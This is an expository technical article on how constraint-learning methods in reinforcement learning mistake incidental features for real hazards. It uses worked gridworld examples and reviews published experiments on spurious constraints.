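# Causal confusion as a source of spurious constraints inferred from demonstrations

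## How constraints are inferred from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from recordings of an expert. Each recording, or demonstration, is a sequence of states and actions. The expert may be a human driver, a person guiding a robot arm, or another program. Some methods copy the expert's actions directly, which gives a cloned policy. Others infer the reward that the expert seems to pursue. Constraint learning methods infer what the expert has to avoid, whatever the reward.

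Engineers can usually specify the main task of a car or robot, such as reaching a destination quickly, but struggle to list every restriction that a competent driver observes on the way. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers who settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars according to traffic, weather, road rules and social norms. Nobody has a formula for these limits, but recordings of driving are plentiful.

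A constraint learner infers constraints only from the expert's behaviour. It identifies states the expert avoided and looks for what they have in common. If every dangerous state in the demonstrations also has some harmless property, the learner may penalise that property instead of the danger. The result is a spurious constraint, a learned prohibition on something the expert was free to do. Mistaking a correlate of the expert's behaviour for its cause in this way is usually called causal confusion.

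### Rewards and constraints

Most constraint learners model the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each state-action pair. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

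A constrained MDP adds a cost function c and a budget ε. The agent still maximises reward, but only among policies that stay within the budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

When costs are never negative and ε is zero, the constraint is hard, meaning the agent may never enter a state-action pair that carries a cost. A positive ε makes the constraint soft. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a soft constraint permits even visits with very high costs, if they are rare enough to keep the average cost within the budget. Early methods in inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the main family of constraint-learning methods, assume hard constraints.

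A constraint can forbid a state, an action or a feature, which is any property that the model records for a state-action pair. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) illustrates the first two with a generic model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one car on one road, a speed limit may rule out every state above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may rule out accelerations above 4 m/s². A feature constraint forbids every state-action pair in which the feature is present, including pairs far from any demonstration. This makes feature constraints useful on a new map, but it also makes a wrong one more harmful.

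Constraint learning takes the task reward, called the nominal reward, as given and attributes any expert behaviour that this reward doesn't explain to constraints. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts from behaviour alone and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. Many rewards qualify (a reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal), so these methods need further assumptions to choose one.

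A penalty in the reward can explain the same demonstrations as a constraint but may not rule out the same behavior in a new environment. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a small example. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a state s, while the second shortest earns 9 and avoids s. The expert always takes the second path. A reward learner can explain this with a penalty on s of slightly more than 1, say 1 + η, and a constraint learner can explain it by forbidding s. Suppose the second path earns only 9 − 2η in a new environment. The path through s is worth 9 − η after the penalty, so an agent using the learned reward would take it, while an agent using the learned constraint would still avoid s.

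Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that differences in rewards or dynamics between the two environments can offset a learned reward correction and make the resulting policy unsafe. They also find that the correction takes fewer samples to learn. Their bound on the number of samples is larger for the constraint learner by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) adds that a single penalty shared by several tasks may not exist, even when the learner knows every task's reward.

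These are good reasons to prefer constraints where safety matters, but they assume that the learner has found the right constraint. A large enough reward can outweigh a mistaken penalty on a harmless feature but not a mistaken hard constraint, so the error persists wherever the constraint is used.

### The inference rule

The reasoning behind constraint learning is that if an expert avoids an option that would have earned more reward, the option is probably forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and the agent's reward depends on how quickly it arrives. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion occupies it in the real world and not in the simulator where the agent trains. An agent that has watched the expert take the longer route over the upper bridge can conclude that something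 is wrong with the lower one, without knowing what.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned the idea into an algorithm for robots and vehicles. Given a safe and roughly optimal demonstration, the algorithm samples other trajectories that reach the same goal at lower cost and obey the known constraints. The expert would have preferred these, so each must break an unknown constraint. An integer program then divides the space into cells and looks for a labelling in which every cell that a demonstration crosses is safe and every lower-cost trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell.

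The rule establishes that at least one thing along the lower-cost trajectory is forbidden, but not which part of the trajectory or which property of that part.

Yue and colleagues state this inference exactly for an action that the expert never chooses in some state. The action's reward advantage is the extra reward from taking it once and then continuing as the expert does. If the advantage is positive, any cost function that explains the expert must assign the action a higher expected cost than the expert's own behaviour, since otherwise the expert could have done better. The action needs no extra cost if its advantage is zero or negative, because the expert had no reason to take it anyway. The theorem assumes that the expert is perfectly optimal and the nominal reward is correct. Real demonstrators satisfy neither condition exactly, so constraints inferred from their behaviour are only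 probable.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still infer that behaviour is forbidden when demonstrators avoid it even though it would earn more reward. They learn a local model of the system's dynamics from safe demonstrations, use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more, and treat these as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour. They combine these examples with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a constrained optimum normally satisfies. The synthetic examples remove the need to collect real data from policies that may be unsafe.

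### The likelihood of a constraint

Many constraint sets can satisfy the rule at once, so a learner needs some way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry rank them by likelihood, using the maximum-entropy model of a noisily rational agent. In this model the probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ), so that good trajectories are common and poor ones rare but possible. For a set D of N independent demonstrations and a candidate constraint set C, the likelihood is

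P(D | C) = Z(C)⁻ᴺ × ∏ exp(R(ξ)) × 1_C(ξ), with the product over all ξ in D.

The indicator 1_C(ξ) equals 1 if the trajectory ξ respects C and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over every trajectory that C allows, and it makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes and approximate otherwise.

The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so the learner can change only C. If C forbids any part of any demonstration, one indicator becomes zero, and so does the whole product. Every C that permits all the demonstrations gives the same product, so the learner can then raise the likelihood only by making Z(C) smaller. Z(C) shrinks when C rules out trajectories, and it shrinks most when C rules out high-reward trajectories, which an unconstrained agent would have been likely to take. Maximising the likelihood therefore means removing as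 much probability as possible without removing a demonstration.

As an invented numerical example, suppose the lower bridge takes 4 minutes, the upper bridge 6 and a long way round 9. Reward is minus the time taken, and the expert crossed by the upper bridge in all ten demonstrations.

| Forbidden | Z(C) | Probability of one upper-bridge trip | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0209 | 0.118 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
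| Long way round | 0.0208 | 0.119 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Lower bridge | 0.0026 | 0.953 | 0.62 |
| Lower bridge and long way round | 0.0025 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper bridge | 0.0184 | 0 | 0 |

Forbidding the lower bridge makes the demonstrations about a billion times more likely, while forbidding the long way round barely changes their likelihood, because few agents would have gone that way. Yet the likelihood is highest when both are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry observe that if the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the likelihood is always highest when it forbids everything that the demonstrations did not contain.

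Their remedy is to consider only minimal constraints (one state, one action or one feature), add them greedily, and stop when the next one barely improves the match between predicted and observed behaviour. They measure the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, and in their gridworld trials they settled on a minimum reduction of 0.1. With the bridges, the first constraint reduces the divergence by about 2.1 and the second by only 0.05, so the procedure would forbid the lower bridge and stop.

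But suppose the lower bridge is also the only wooden one. The constraints "avoid the lion" and "avoid wood" would then remove exactly the same trajectories, so they would have the same Z(C) and the same likelihood. More demonstrations of crossing the upper bridge would not distinguish them. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls constraint inference ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well.

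### The neural version

Checking candidate constraints one by one is impractical when states are continuous, such as joint angles or vehicle speeds, so Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator with a neural network that outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed) for each state-action pair. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise nominal reward under the current constraint, which is initially arbitrary. In the second, the learner adjusts the network to raise its output on state-action pairs from the expert's demonstrations and lower it on those from the policy's trajectories. The policy then has to find another way to earn reward, and the cycle repeats until it behaves like the expert. Another term in the objective favours outputs close to 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary. *Learning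 Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the cost function in a closely related method as a classifier chosen to best distinguish the states the learned policy visits from those the expert visits. Such a classifier locates what the expert avoids efficiently, but it can use any input that separates the two groups, and nothing in the objective requires that input to be the reason for the avoidance.

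### Causes, incidental features and confounders

In an everyday example, a man walks to work along a street where a tall building shades one stretch of pavement. On winter mornings, the shade leaves ice on that stretch and frost on the windscreens of the cars parked along it. He crosses to the other side to avoid the ice. Someone who watches him for a month will find that he crosses almost exactly where the windscreens are frosted.

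The ice causes the detour. In constraint learning, it is the hazard, the property that makes a state dangerous and leads the demonstrator to avoid it. The frost on the windscreens is an incidental feature, because it accompanies the hazard but he would still cross if there were frost and no ice. The shade is a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature and the behaviour and so makes them correlate. Sometimes the hazard itself is the confounder, as in a common driving example in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), where a danger on the road both makes the expert brake and switches on the brake indicator.

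The observer could settle the matter by intervening. Instead of waiting for frosted windscreens to turn up, she could spray the windscreens white on a dry stretch and see whether the man crosses. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses different notation for the two situations. P(crosses | frost) is the probability that he crosses where the observer happens to see frost, and it is high. P(crosses | do(frost)) is the probability that he crosses when somebody has put the frost there, and it is no higher than on any other stretch. A constraint learner that only receives recordings can estimate the first probability, but it would need the second to determine whether frost belongs in the constraint.

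A learner that infers the constraint "never walk beside frosted cars" will behave well on this street. Elsewhere, it will take pointless detours around frosted cars and walk onto the ice wherever no cars are parked. The second failure is easy to overlook because the term "spurious constraint" suggests only overcaution.

### Three kinds of error

A learned constraint can be wrong in several ways, which call for different remedies. It can forbid too much because the demonstrations have thin coverage, meaning that they visit only a small share of the permitted states and feature combinations. For example, a man never walks through the park because it is not on his way, and the learner infers that the park is off limits. Some methods accept this error deliberately. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) mentions an approach that treats all unseen behaviour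 as unsafe and restricts the agent to mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories, which is safe but limits what the agent can do.

The learner can also mistake noise for a constraint. If the man crosses one morning to post a letter, a learner with only a few recordings may infer a rule from it. Anwar and colleagues note that their network tends to overfit when data are limited, and Scobee and Sastry use a stopping threshold partly to exclude constraints that improve the fit only marginally. More demonstrations of the same kind usually help, because a chance event is unlikely to recur in many of them.

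The third error, choosing the wrong feature, is the subject here. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because the correlation between frost and ice will be just as strong in the next thousand recordings. Kaddour and colleagues make the general point that when the data do not identify a causal quantity, no amount of such data will isolate it. The error can also go unnoticed for a long time. *CIVIL* (2025) shows, using a linear model of cloned policies, that weights on the wrong inputs do no harm as long as the correlations from training persist, but produce wrong actions once these change. A network trained to separate two sets of states is vulnerable to the same problem, although the result does not cover learned constraints.

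A preference for small constraint sets also does little to prevent spurious constraints. Scobee and Sastry suggest measuring size by the number of minimal constraints, and by this measure "frosted windscreens" and "ice" each count as one. If the model has no feature for ice, the learner can only list the icy paving stones one at a time, so the single wrong feature looks simpler than the correct list.

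Learners can often choose the wrong constraint because the demonstrations cover too few combinations of conditions. Under the likelihood above, a constraint that rules out even one demonstration has probability zero, so a single recorded walk past frosted cars on dry pavement would eliminate "frosted windscreens". (A neural learner has no such sharp cut-off and would probably need more than one such walk.) But demonstrations that cover every street in the town still can't distinguish the two explanations if frost and ice occur together on every street.

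## A gridworld in which colour is mistaken for danger

Frost and ice always occurred together on the man's walk to work, so no one could have used recordings of him to tell them apart. A constraint learner can also pick the wrong feature when the two features sometimes occur separately on the map. The gridworld below is a constructed example, worked out on paper and not taken from an experiment, and it can be checked with a pocket calculator. It concerns a learned constraint, not a cloned policy or a learned reward.

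A gridworld is a board of square tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. Each step has a reward of -1, and three routes lead from the start to the goal. Route A takes 4 steps and crosses a red, hot tile. Route B takes 5 steps and crosses a red, cool tile. Route C takes 6 steps and crosses no red or hot tile. Hot tiles damage the agent, so the demonstrator has to avoid them, but colour has no effect. The learner has a record of the colour and temperature of every tile, so the right constraint is among those it can choose. It also has the nominal reward and uses the noisily rational model from the previous section, in which the probability of a route is proportional to exp(reward).

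| Route | Reward | Tile crossed | Probability, no constraint | Probability, "no hot tiles" | Probability, "no red tiles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | red, hot | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −5 | red, cool | 0.245 | 0.731 | 0 |
| C | −6 | neither | 0.090 | 0.269 | 1 |

The unconstrained probabilities are e⁻⁴, e⁻⁵ and e⁻⁶ (0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0025), each divided by their sum of 0.0275. Forbidding hot tiles removes A and rescales the other two probabilities, so a demonstrator who obeys the true constraint takes B nearly three times in four.

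But suppose all N demonstrations happen to take C. The probability of this is 0.269ᴺ if hot tiles are forbidden and 1 if red tiles are. Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of "red" by 1/0.269, or 3.72, so after N of them the odds are 3.72ᴺ to 1 in favour of the wrong feature.

### Why the broader prohibition wins

"Red" forbids everything that "hot" forbids, and B as well. It removes 0.910 of the nominal probability, compared with 0.665 for "hot", and no demonstration contradicts it, so the broader feature has the higher likelihood. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) also selects the tightest constraint that leaves every demonstration possible.

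Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) warn about this effect in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*. They infer constraints on simulated pendulums by dividing the range of angles and speeds into 100 cells. They advise making candidate regions equal in size, because a larger region can "explain away" more of the demonstrator's suboptimal behaviour. This advice works for cells, whose size the engineer chooses, but it is not much help with features, since red covers two tiles on this board and hot covers one.

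Psychologists call a similar preference the size principle. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) explains it by random sampling. If examples are drawn at random from a concept, each is more probable when the concept is smaller. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of someone who sees the numbers 2 and 8 and must guess the rule behind them. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only seven powers of two (counting 1), so under random sampling the two examples favour "powers of two" by (50/7)², or about 51 to 1. In constraint learning, the examples are permitted routes, and a broader prohibition leaves fewer of them.

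"Hot" leaves two routes open and "red" leaves one, so if the demonstrator chose at random among the permitted routes, each trip along C would double the odds for "red". The odds rise faster because, in the model, a demonstrator is more likely to take the shorter of two open routes. The strength of this preference depends on a rationality parameter β, which multiplies the reward and is 1 in the table. Each trip along C multiplies the odds by 1 + e^β. At β = 2 the factor is 8.4, and as β grows the learner approaches certainty after a single demonstration.

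At that extreme, where the demonstrator is assumed to be perfectly optimal, the 2018 algorithm of Chou and colleagues infers that every route with a lower cost than C contains something forbidden. A and B are then both unsafe, so "hot" alone cannot be the answer. Their method also allows for a demonstrator whose cost is up to 1 + δ times the optimum. With δ = 0.2, a demonstration that costs 6 shows only that the best permitted route costs at least 5. That rules out A and leaves B undecided, which is all the data justify. With δ = 0.1, the best permitted route would have to cost at least 5.45, and B would again count as unsafe. A fairly small change in the demonstrator's assumed skill therefore determines whether the method treats the cool tile as dangerous.

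### The greedy steps

Scobee and Sastry's greedy procedure adds constraints as long as they noticeably reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When every demonstration takes C, this divergence is −ln of the probability that the model gives to C, so it starts at −ln 0.090 = 2.41.

In the first round, adding "red" would raise the probability of C to 1 and reduce the divergence by 2.41, to zero. Adding "hot" would raise the probability only to 0.269 and reduce the divergence by 1.09, to 1.31. The learner therefore adds "red". In the second round, "hot" would not reduce the divergence, because the only route it rules out is A, which "red" has already removed. The procedure stops, and the learner returns a constraint set that doesn't include "hot".

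Replacing greedy search with an exhaustive one would not correct this error. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds their greedy procedure has removed at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. For one round that fraction is 1, and "red" does remove everything that any constraint could remove without contradicting a demonstration. An exhaustive search would find "red" tied with "red and hot together". A penalty on the number of constraints, the usual precaution against overfitting, would then discard the true constraint, "hot", as superfluous and keep the spurious one, "red".

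The size of each reduction is −ln(1 − removed probability), which does not depend on the demonstrations. Demonstrations matter only because they eliminate any candidate constraint they break. "Red" therefore ranks above "hot" before any demonstration is recorded and stays there until someone walks over a red tile. When Stocking and colleagues know the demonstrator's objective in advance, they use this property to do most of the computation before seeing the demonstrations, and can then infer constraints almost immediately.

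They also propose a way to compute how confident the learner should be in a constraint it has found. Let p be the prior probability that the constraint exists, and Φ the share of nominal trajectories that would break it. After N demonstrations that all respect it, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

p / (p + (1 − Φ)ᴺ(1 − p))

For "red", Φ is 0.910. With p = 0.5, the formula gives "red" a probability of 92% after one trip along C and 99.9% after three. But it compares "red" only with the absence of any constraint. Stocking and colleagues state this assumption and leave the general case to future work, because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The 99.9% is good evidence that something keeps the demonstrator off the shorter routes, but it does not show whether that is colour or heat.

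If the model included neither colour nor temperature, the learner would have to forbid individual tiles. It would first forbid the tile on A, for a reduction of 1.09, and then the tile on B, for a further 1.31. The resulting agent would behave exactly like one that avoids red on this board, but nothing it had learned would apply to any other board.

### Too few demonstrations

An unbroken run of trips along C is unlikely when only hot tiles are forbidden, and it becomes more unlikely with every demonstration.

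| Demonstrations | Probability that all take C | Odds for "red" over "hot" if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 14 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 51 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 711 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 505,000 to 1 |

In every row, the probability is one divided by the odds. This is an instance of the universal bound. According to *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017), a true hypothesis has a probability of at most 1/k of producing data that favour a given false one by k to 1. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) quotes the statistician Royall's summary that "strong evidence cannot be misleading very often". The bound holds because any data set that favours "red" by k to 1 is at most 1/k as probable under "hot" as under "red". The probabilities of all such data sets under "red" cannot add up to more than 1, so under "hot" they cannot add up to more than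 1/k. The bound still holds if the learner checks the odds after every demonstration and stops as soon as they look convincing.

Under these assumptions, it is reasonable to prefer the broader feature. This preference is occasionally wrong when there are very few demonstrations, but more demonstrations correct it. With three demonstrations, the probability that at least one follows B is 98%. That trip reduces the likelihood of "red" to zero, and the greedy procedure then adds "hot".

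The result depends on these assumptions, and independence is probably the easiest to break. If one person tries C on the first day, with a probability of 0.27, and then repeats it nine times out of habit, the learner multiplies ten factors of 3.72 and gets odds of 505,000 to 1. But the recordings contain only one real choice, so they support odds of 3.72 to 1. Ten demonstrations from ten people who had not watched each other would be far safer to treat as independent.

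### When every red tile is hot

If the tile on B is also hot, the true constraint rules out both A and B, and the demonstrator always takes C. As with the lion and the wooden bridge, the two explanations rule out the same routes, so their likelihood ratio stays at 1 for any number of demonstrations. A greedy program would presumably add whichever feature came first in its list.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 1 here, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A designer who considers heat four times as likely a reason as colour will still do so after any number of trips along C. In the original example, a designer with the same 4 to 1 prior would still favour "hot" after one misleading demonstration but not after two. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior over constraints, as do Anwar and colleagues, so the two explanations remain equally likely.

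The term that Anwar and colleagues add to keep their network from forbidding too much would not help either. A network that responds to redness and one that responds to heat would give identical outputs for all three routes on this board, and so receive identical penalties. To distinguish between them, the term would have to treat the two features differently, for instance by penalising constraints on colour more heavily. That is a prior, and it requires someone to know beforehand that colour is the less likely danger.

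The learner could also keep both hypotheses. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* describes a model that averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. With equal weights on "red" and "hot", it would give a cool red tile and a hot blue tile each a one-half probability of being forbidden. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, use a stricter rule for robot constraints. A state counts as unsafe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids it, and as safe only if every such constraint permits it. On this board, their rule would return "unsure" for both tiles. The learner would still not have identified which feature matters, but a planner could tell which tiles are uncertain.

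### When the nominal reward leaves something out

In this variant, the cool tile is back on B, but the route has a rough surface that is legal but unpleasant to walk on. B's true reward is −8, but the learner has no measure of roughness and continues to use −5. The demonstrator weighs B at e⁻⁸ against C at e⁻⁶ and takes C with a probability of 0.881. The probability that ten demonstrations in a row take C is 0.28. If they do, the learner, reasoning as before, computes odds of about 505,000 to 1 for "red".

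More than one in four batches of ten demonstrations now produce misleading evidence this strong, although the universal bound allows at most one in 505,000. The bound holds only if one of the hypotheses gives the true probabilities of the data, and both include the wrong reward for B. With the correct reward, each trip along C would favour "red" by a factor of only 1.14, and ten trips by 3.6. A greedy learner would still choose "red", which would reduce divergence by 2.14, against 2.02 for "hot". But a modest prior in favour of heat would be enough to reverse that choice, whereas it could hardly overcome odds of 505,000 to 1.

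Statisticians have partial remedies for likelihoods based on an imperfect working model. *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* (2016) reports that, under certain conditions, a robust adjustment factor can make the likelihood ratio a valid measure of evidence again. In this example, an adjustment that only weakened the evidence would bring the ratio of 505,000 closer to 1 but would not make it favour "hot", and the learner would still lack the fact that explains the detour.

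Whether more demonstrations help depends on the true reward. At −8, the demonstrator takes B about once in eight trips, so thirty recordings have a 98% chance of including such a trip, and a single one eliminates "red". If the surface is worse, with a true reward of −12, there is a 78% chance that a hundred demonstrations will all take C, by which point the learner's odds in favour of "red" will have reached about 10⁵⁷ to 1. A hundred recordings would make the error vanishingly rare at −8, but at −12 they mostly make the learner more confident.

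In 2018, Chou and colleagues assumed a known cost function to avoid a related problem. If a learner treats constraints as penalties, they argue, it cannot tell whether a demonstrator made a movement to avoid a penalty or to improve the cost of the trajectory. Fixing the cost function removes this ambiguity only if the function is right. In 2020, they acknowledged that learners rarely know it exactly and extended the method to a range of possible cost functions. Suppose the reward of B could be anywhere between −8 and −5. If a perfectly optimal demonstrator takes C, then A must contain something forbidden, but B may just be unattractive. The learner therefore forbids the tile on A and leaves the one on B open.

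Chou and colleagues show that uncertainty about the cost function can only reduce what a learner can infer, and that the kind of uncertainty matters more than the number of unknown parameters. In a two-dimensional test, they let 20 parameters vary, all of which penalised long paths, and still recovered the whole obstacle. When they used only two parameters but allowed negative values, the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible, so the method could not certify any state as safe or unsafe. An engineer therefore has to suspect that something like roughness affects the reward before the range of possible rewards can include it, and should not make that range so wide that it could explain any behaviour.

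Another option is to learn the nominal reward from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. Scobee and Sastry call the result a baseline model. They used one in an experiment with people walking around an obstacle, learning the reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle. On the board, recordings from when the tile on A was still cold would have shown that people disliked B anyway. Most people would have taken A, so measuring how much they disliked B might take many recordings.

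Some recent methods still depend on a correct reward. Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume a known reward in their main setting and treat an unknown one in an appendix. If B ran close to C, their method could use a walk over the rough surface as a synthetic example of forbidden behaviour.

Work on learning rewards, rather than constraints, gives some idea of how serious a wrong model of the demonstrator can be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, although under further assumptions the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a demonstrator may depart from each of the standard models before the inferences become unsound. Those studies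 infer an unknown reward from a wrong model of human choice, whereas in the gridworld the model of choice is right and the reward is wrong. The theorems therefore do not carry over directly, but a constraint learner relies on both a model of choice and a reward.

### The learned constraints on a new map

A second board shows how each constraint affects the agent in a different layout. It has two rooms joined by a door, and each step again costs 1. In the first room, the direct path to the door crosses a cool red tile. In the second, the direct path to the goal crosses a hot blue tile. Each direct path takes 3 steps, and going around the tile takes 5. The agent always chooses the best route that its constraint allows.

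| Learned constraint | Cool red tile | Hot blue tile | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No hot tiles" | crosses | goes around | −8 |
| "No red tiles" | goes around | crosses | −8 |
| Both | goes around | goes around | −10 |
| The two tiles of the old board | crosses | crosses | −6 |

The agent that learned "no red tiles" takes two extra steps to avoid a harmless red tile and then walks onto a dangerous one that isn't red. It would have been safe on the first board, where every hot tile was also red.

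Avoiding both features is safe on this board but takes 10 steps instead of 8. A planner that crosses only tiles known to be safe would take the same path if the learner had returned "unsure" for cool red and hot blue tiles. On a board with many red tiles, though, such a planner might find no route.

Total reward doesn't distinguish the agent with "no hot tiles" from the agent with "no red tiles", because both earn −8. The "no red tiles" agent wastes steps in the first room but saves the same number in the second by crossing the hot tile.

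## False constraints in published gridworld experiments

Published gridworld experiments report many false constraints, but most of those they describe are single tiles that no demonstrator happened to visit. Few of these experiments could have shown a learner mistaking a tile's colour for the source of danger, because they gave it no misleading feature to choose. All but one of the experiments test learned constraints, and the exception, a set of tasks called Confusing Minigrid, tests rewards learned from preferences.

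### Scobee and Sastry's grid

Scobee and Sastry tested their greedy procedure on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner and can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. Its reward is minus the distance travelled. Some cells produce a feature called green or blue. The true environment has constraints on features, actions and states, which the learner has to infer from 100 simulated demonstrations.

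With a threshold of 0.1, the procedure selected constraints of all three kinds, and they matched the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed. Since the feature constraint it found was real, the test shows that the procedure can find a feature that matters, but not how it treats a colour that merely accompanies a danger.

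Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, and averaged the results over ten independent draws. They define the false-positive rate as the share of selected constraints that don't exist in the true environment. The rate rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned model could match the recorded behaviour very closely and still contain many false constraints.

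A short calculation explains both trends. As on the board with red and hot tiles, a constraint that removes a share q of the remaining probability reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − q). With a threshold d, the learner therefore accepts any constraint that no demonstration violates if q is more than 1 − e⁻ᵈ, or about 9.5% at d = 0.1. Suppose the learner has already found the real constraints, and a harmless tile lies on a share q of the remaining routes. The probability that N independent demonstrations all miss the tile is (1 − q)ᴺ, which equals e⁻ᵈᴺ for a tile exactly at the threshold.

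| Demonstrations | Chance of missing the tile, d = 0.1 | Chance of missing the tile, d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 37% |

This kind of false positive should almost never occur at the main experiment's settings, even with 81 cells to choose from. But the calculation assumes that demonstrators sometimes cross the harmless tile, so it doesn't apply to a colour that appears only on dangerous tiles, which they never cross.

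### People walking around an obstacle

For the second experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned the baseline model described earlier and used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and let the algorithm select only state constraints. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room but did not mark every cell it covered. It also marked three cells that Scobee and Sastry call spurious. They note that marking the rest of the obstacle would have required a lower threshold, which could have added more spurious cells.

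They don't investigate why people stayed out of those three cells, so any explanation is an interpretation. The volunteers may have missed the cells by chance. If each of the 16 had supplied a single walk, there would be a 19% probability that none of them entered a harmless cell that lies on one route in ten. Another possibility is that people leave some space around an obstacle, and a margin of one foot is enough to cover a ring of cells around it.

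A less obvious possibility is that a harmless cell lay directly in front of or behind the obstacle. Most straight walks through the obstacle would also pass through that cell, so forbidding it removes many of the same walks as forbidding part of the obstacle. People who detour around the obstacle have little reason to step into the cell, so the recordings may contain no visit that would reveal the mistake. The calculation above doesn't cover this case, because the learner may select the harmless cell before finding the real constraint. Scobee and Sastry observe a related effect among the obstacle cells: the constraints the algorithm selected made the obstacle cells it left unmarked unlikely to be visited, so adding them would have made little difference.

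These explanations have different consequences in another room. If the cells were an accident of sampling, more walks would correct them. A margin would still be sensible in the new room if it moved with the obstacle, but the algorithm learned fixed cells. The algorithm had no information about colour or any other feature of the floor, so it cannot have mistaken colour for danger in any of the three cells.

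### Random colours and unvisited tiles

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, reused the 9-by-9 grid and its false-positive measure. Their method learns soft constraints as penalties subtracted from the nominal reward, then converts each penalty into a probability that something is forbidden. When they counted anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as forbidden, their method did better than the best version of Scobee and Sastry's method with few demonstrations and about as well with many.

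They also generated new grids with six blue tiles, six green tiles and six forbidden tiles, all chosen at random, and made one action in ten fail. False positives and false negatives both fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew. But random placement breaks any consistent link between a tile's colour and whether it is forbidden. On average, fewer than one of the six forbidden tiles would be blue, and demonstrators could walk over most of the other blue tiles.

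The update rule used by Glazier and colleagues suggests that if all six forbidden tiles were red and no other tile was, their method would mostly penalise the colour rather than the individual tiles. The method has one weight for each tile and one for each colour. It changes each weight in proportion to how much more often the feature appears in the model's predicted trajectories than in the demonstrations. Every visit to one of the six tiles is also a visit to red, so the update for red is the sum of the updates for the six tiles. If all weights start at zero and demonstrators avoid the six tiles equally, red's weight is always six times that of each tile, however many demonstrations there are. If the total penalty on a forbidden tile were 50, about 43 would be for being red and 7 for being that particular tile. A harmless red tile on a new map would then be penalised 43. They did not run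 this case, but it follows from their formula.

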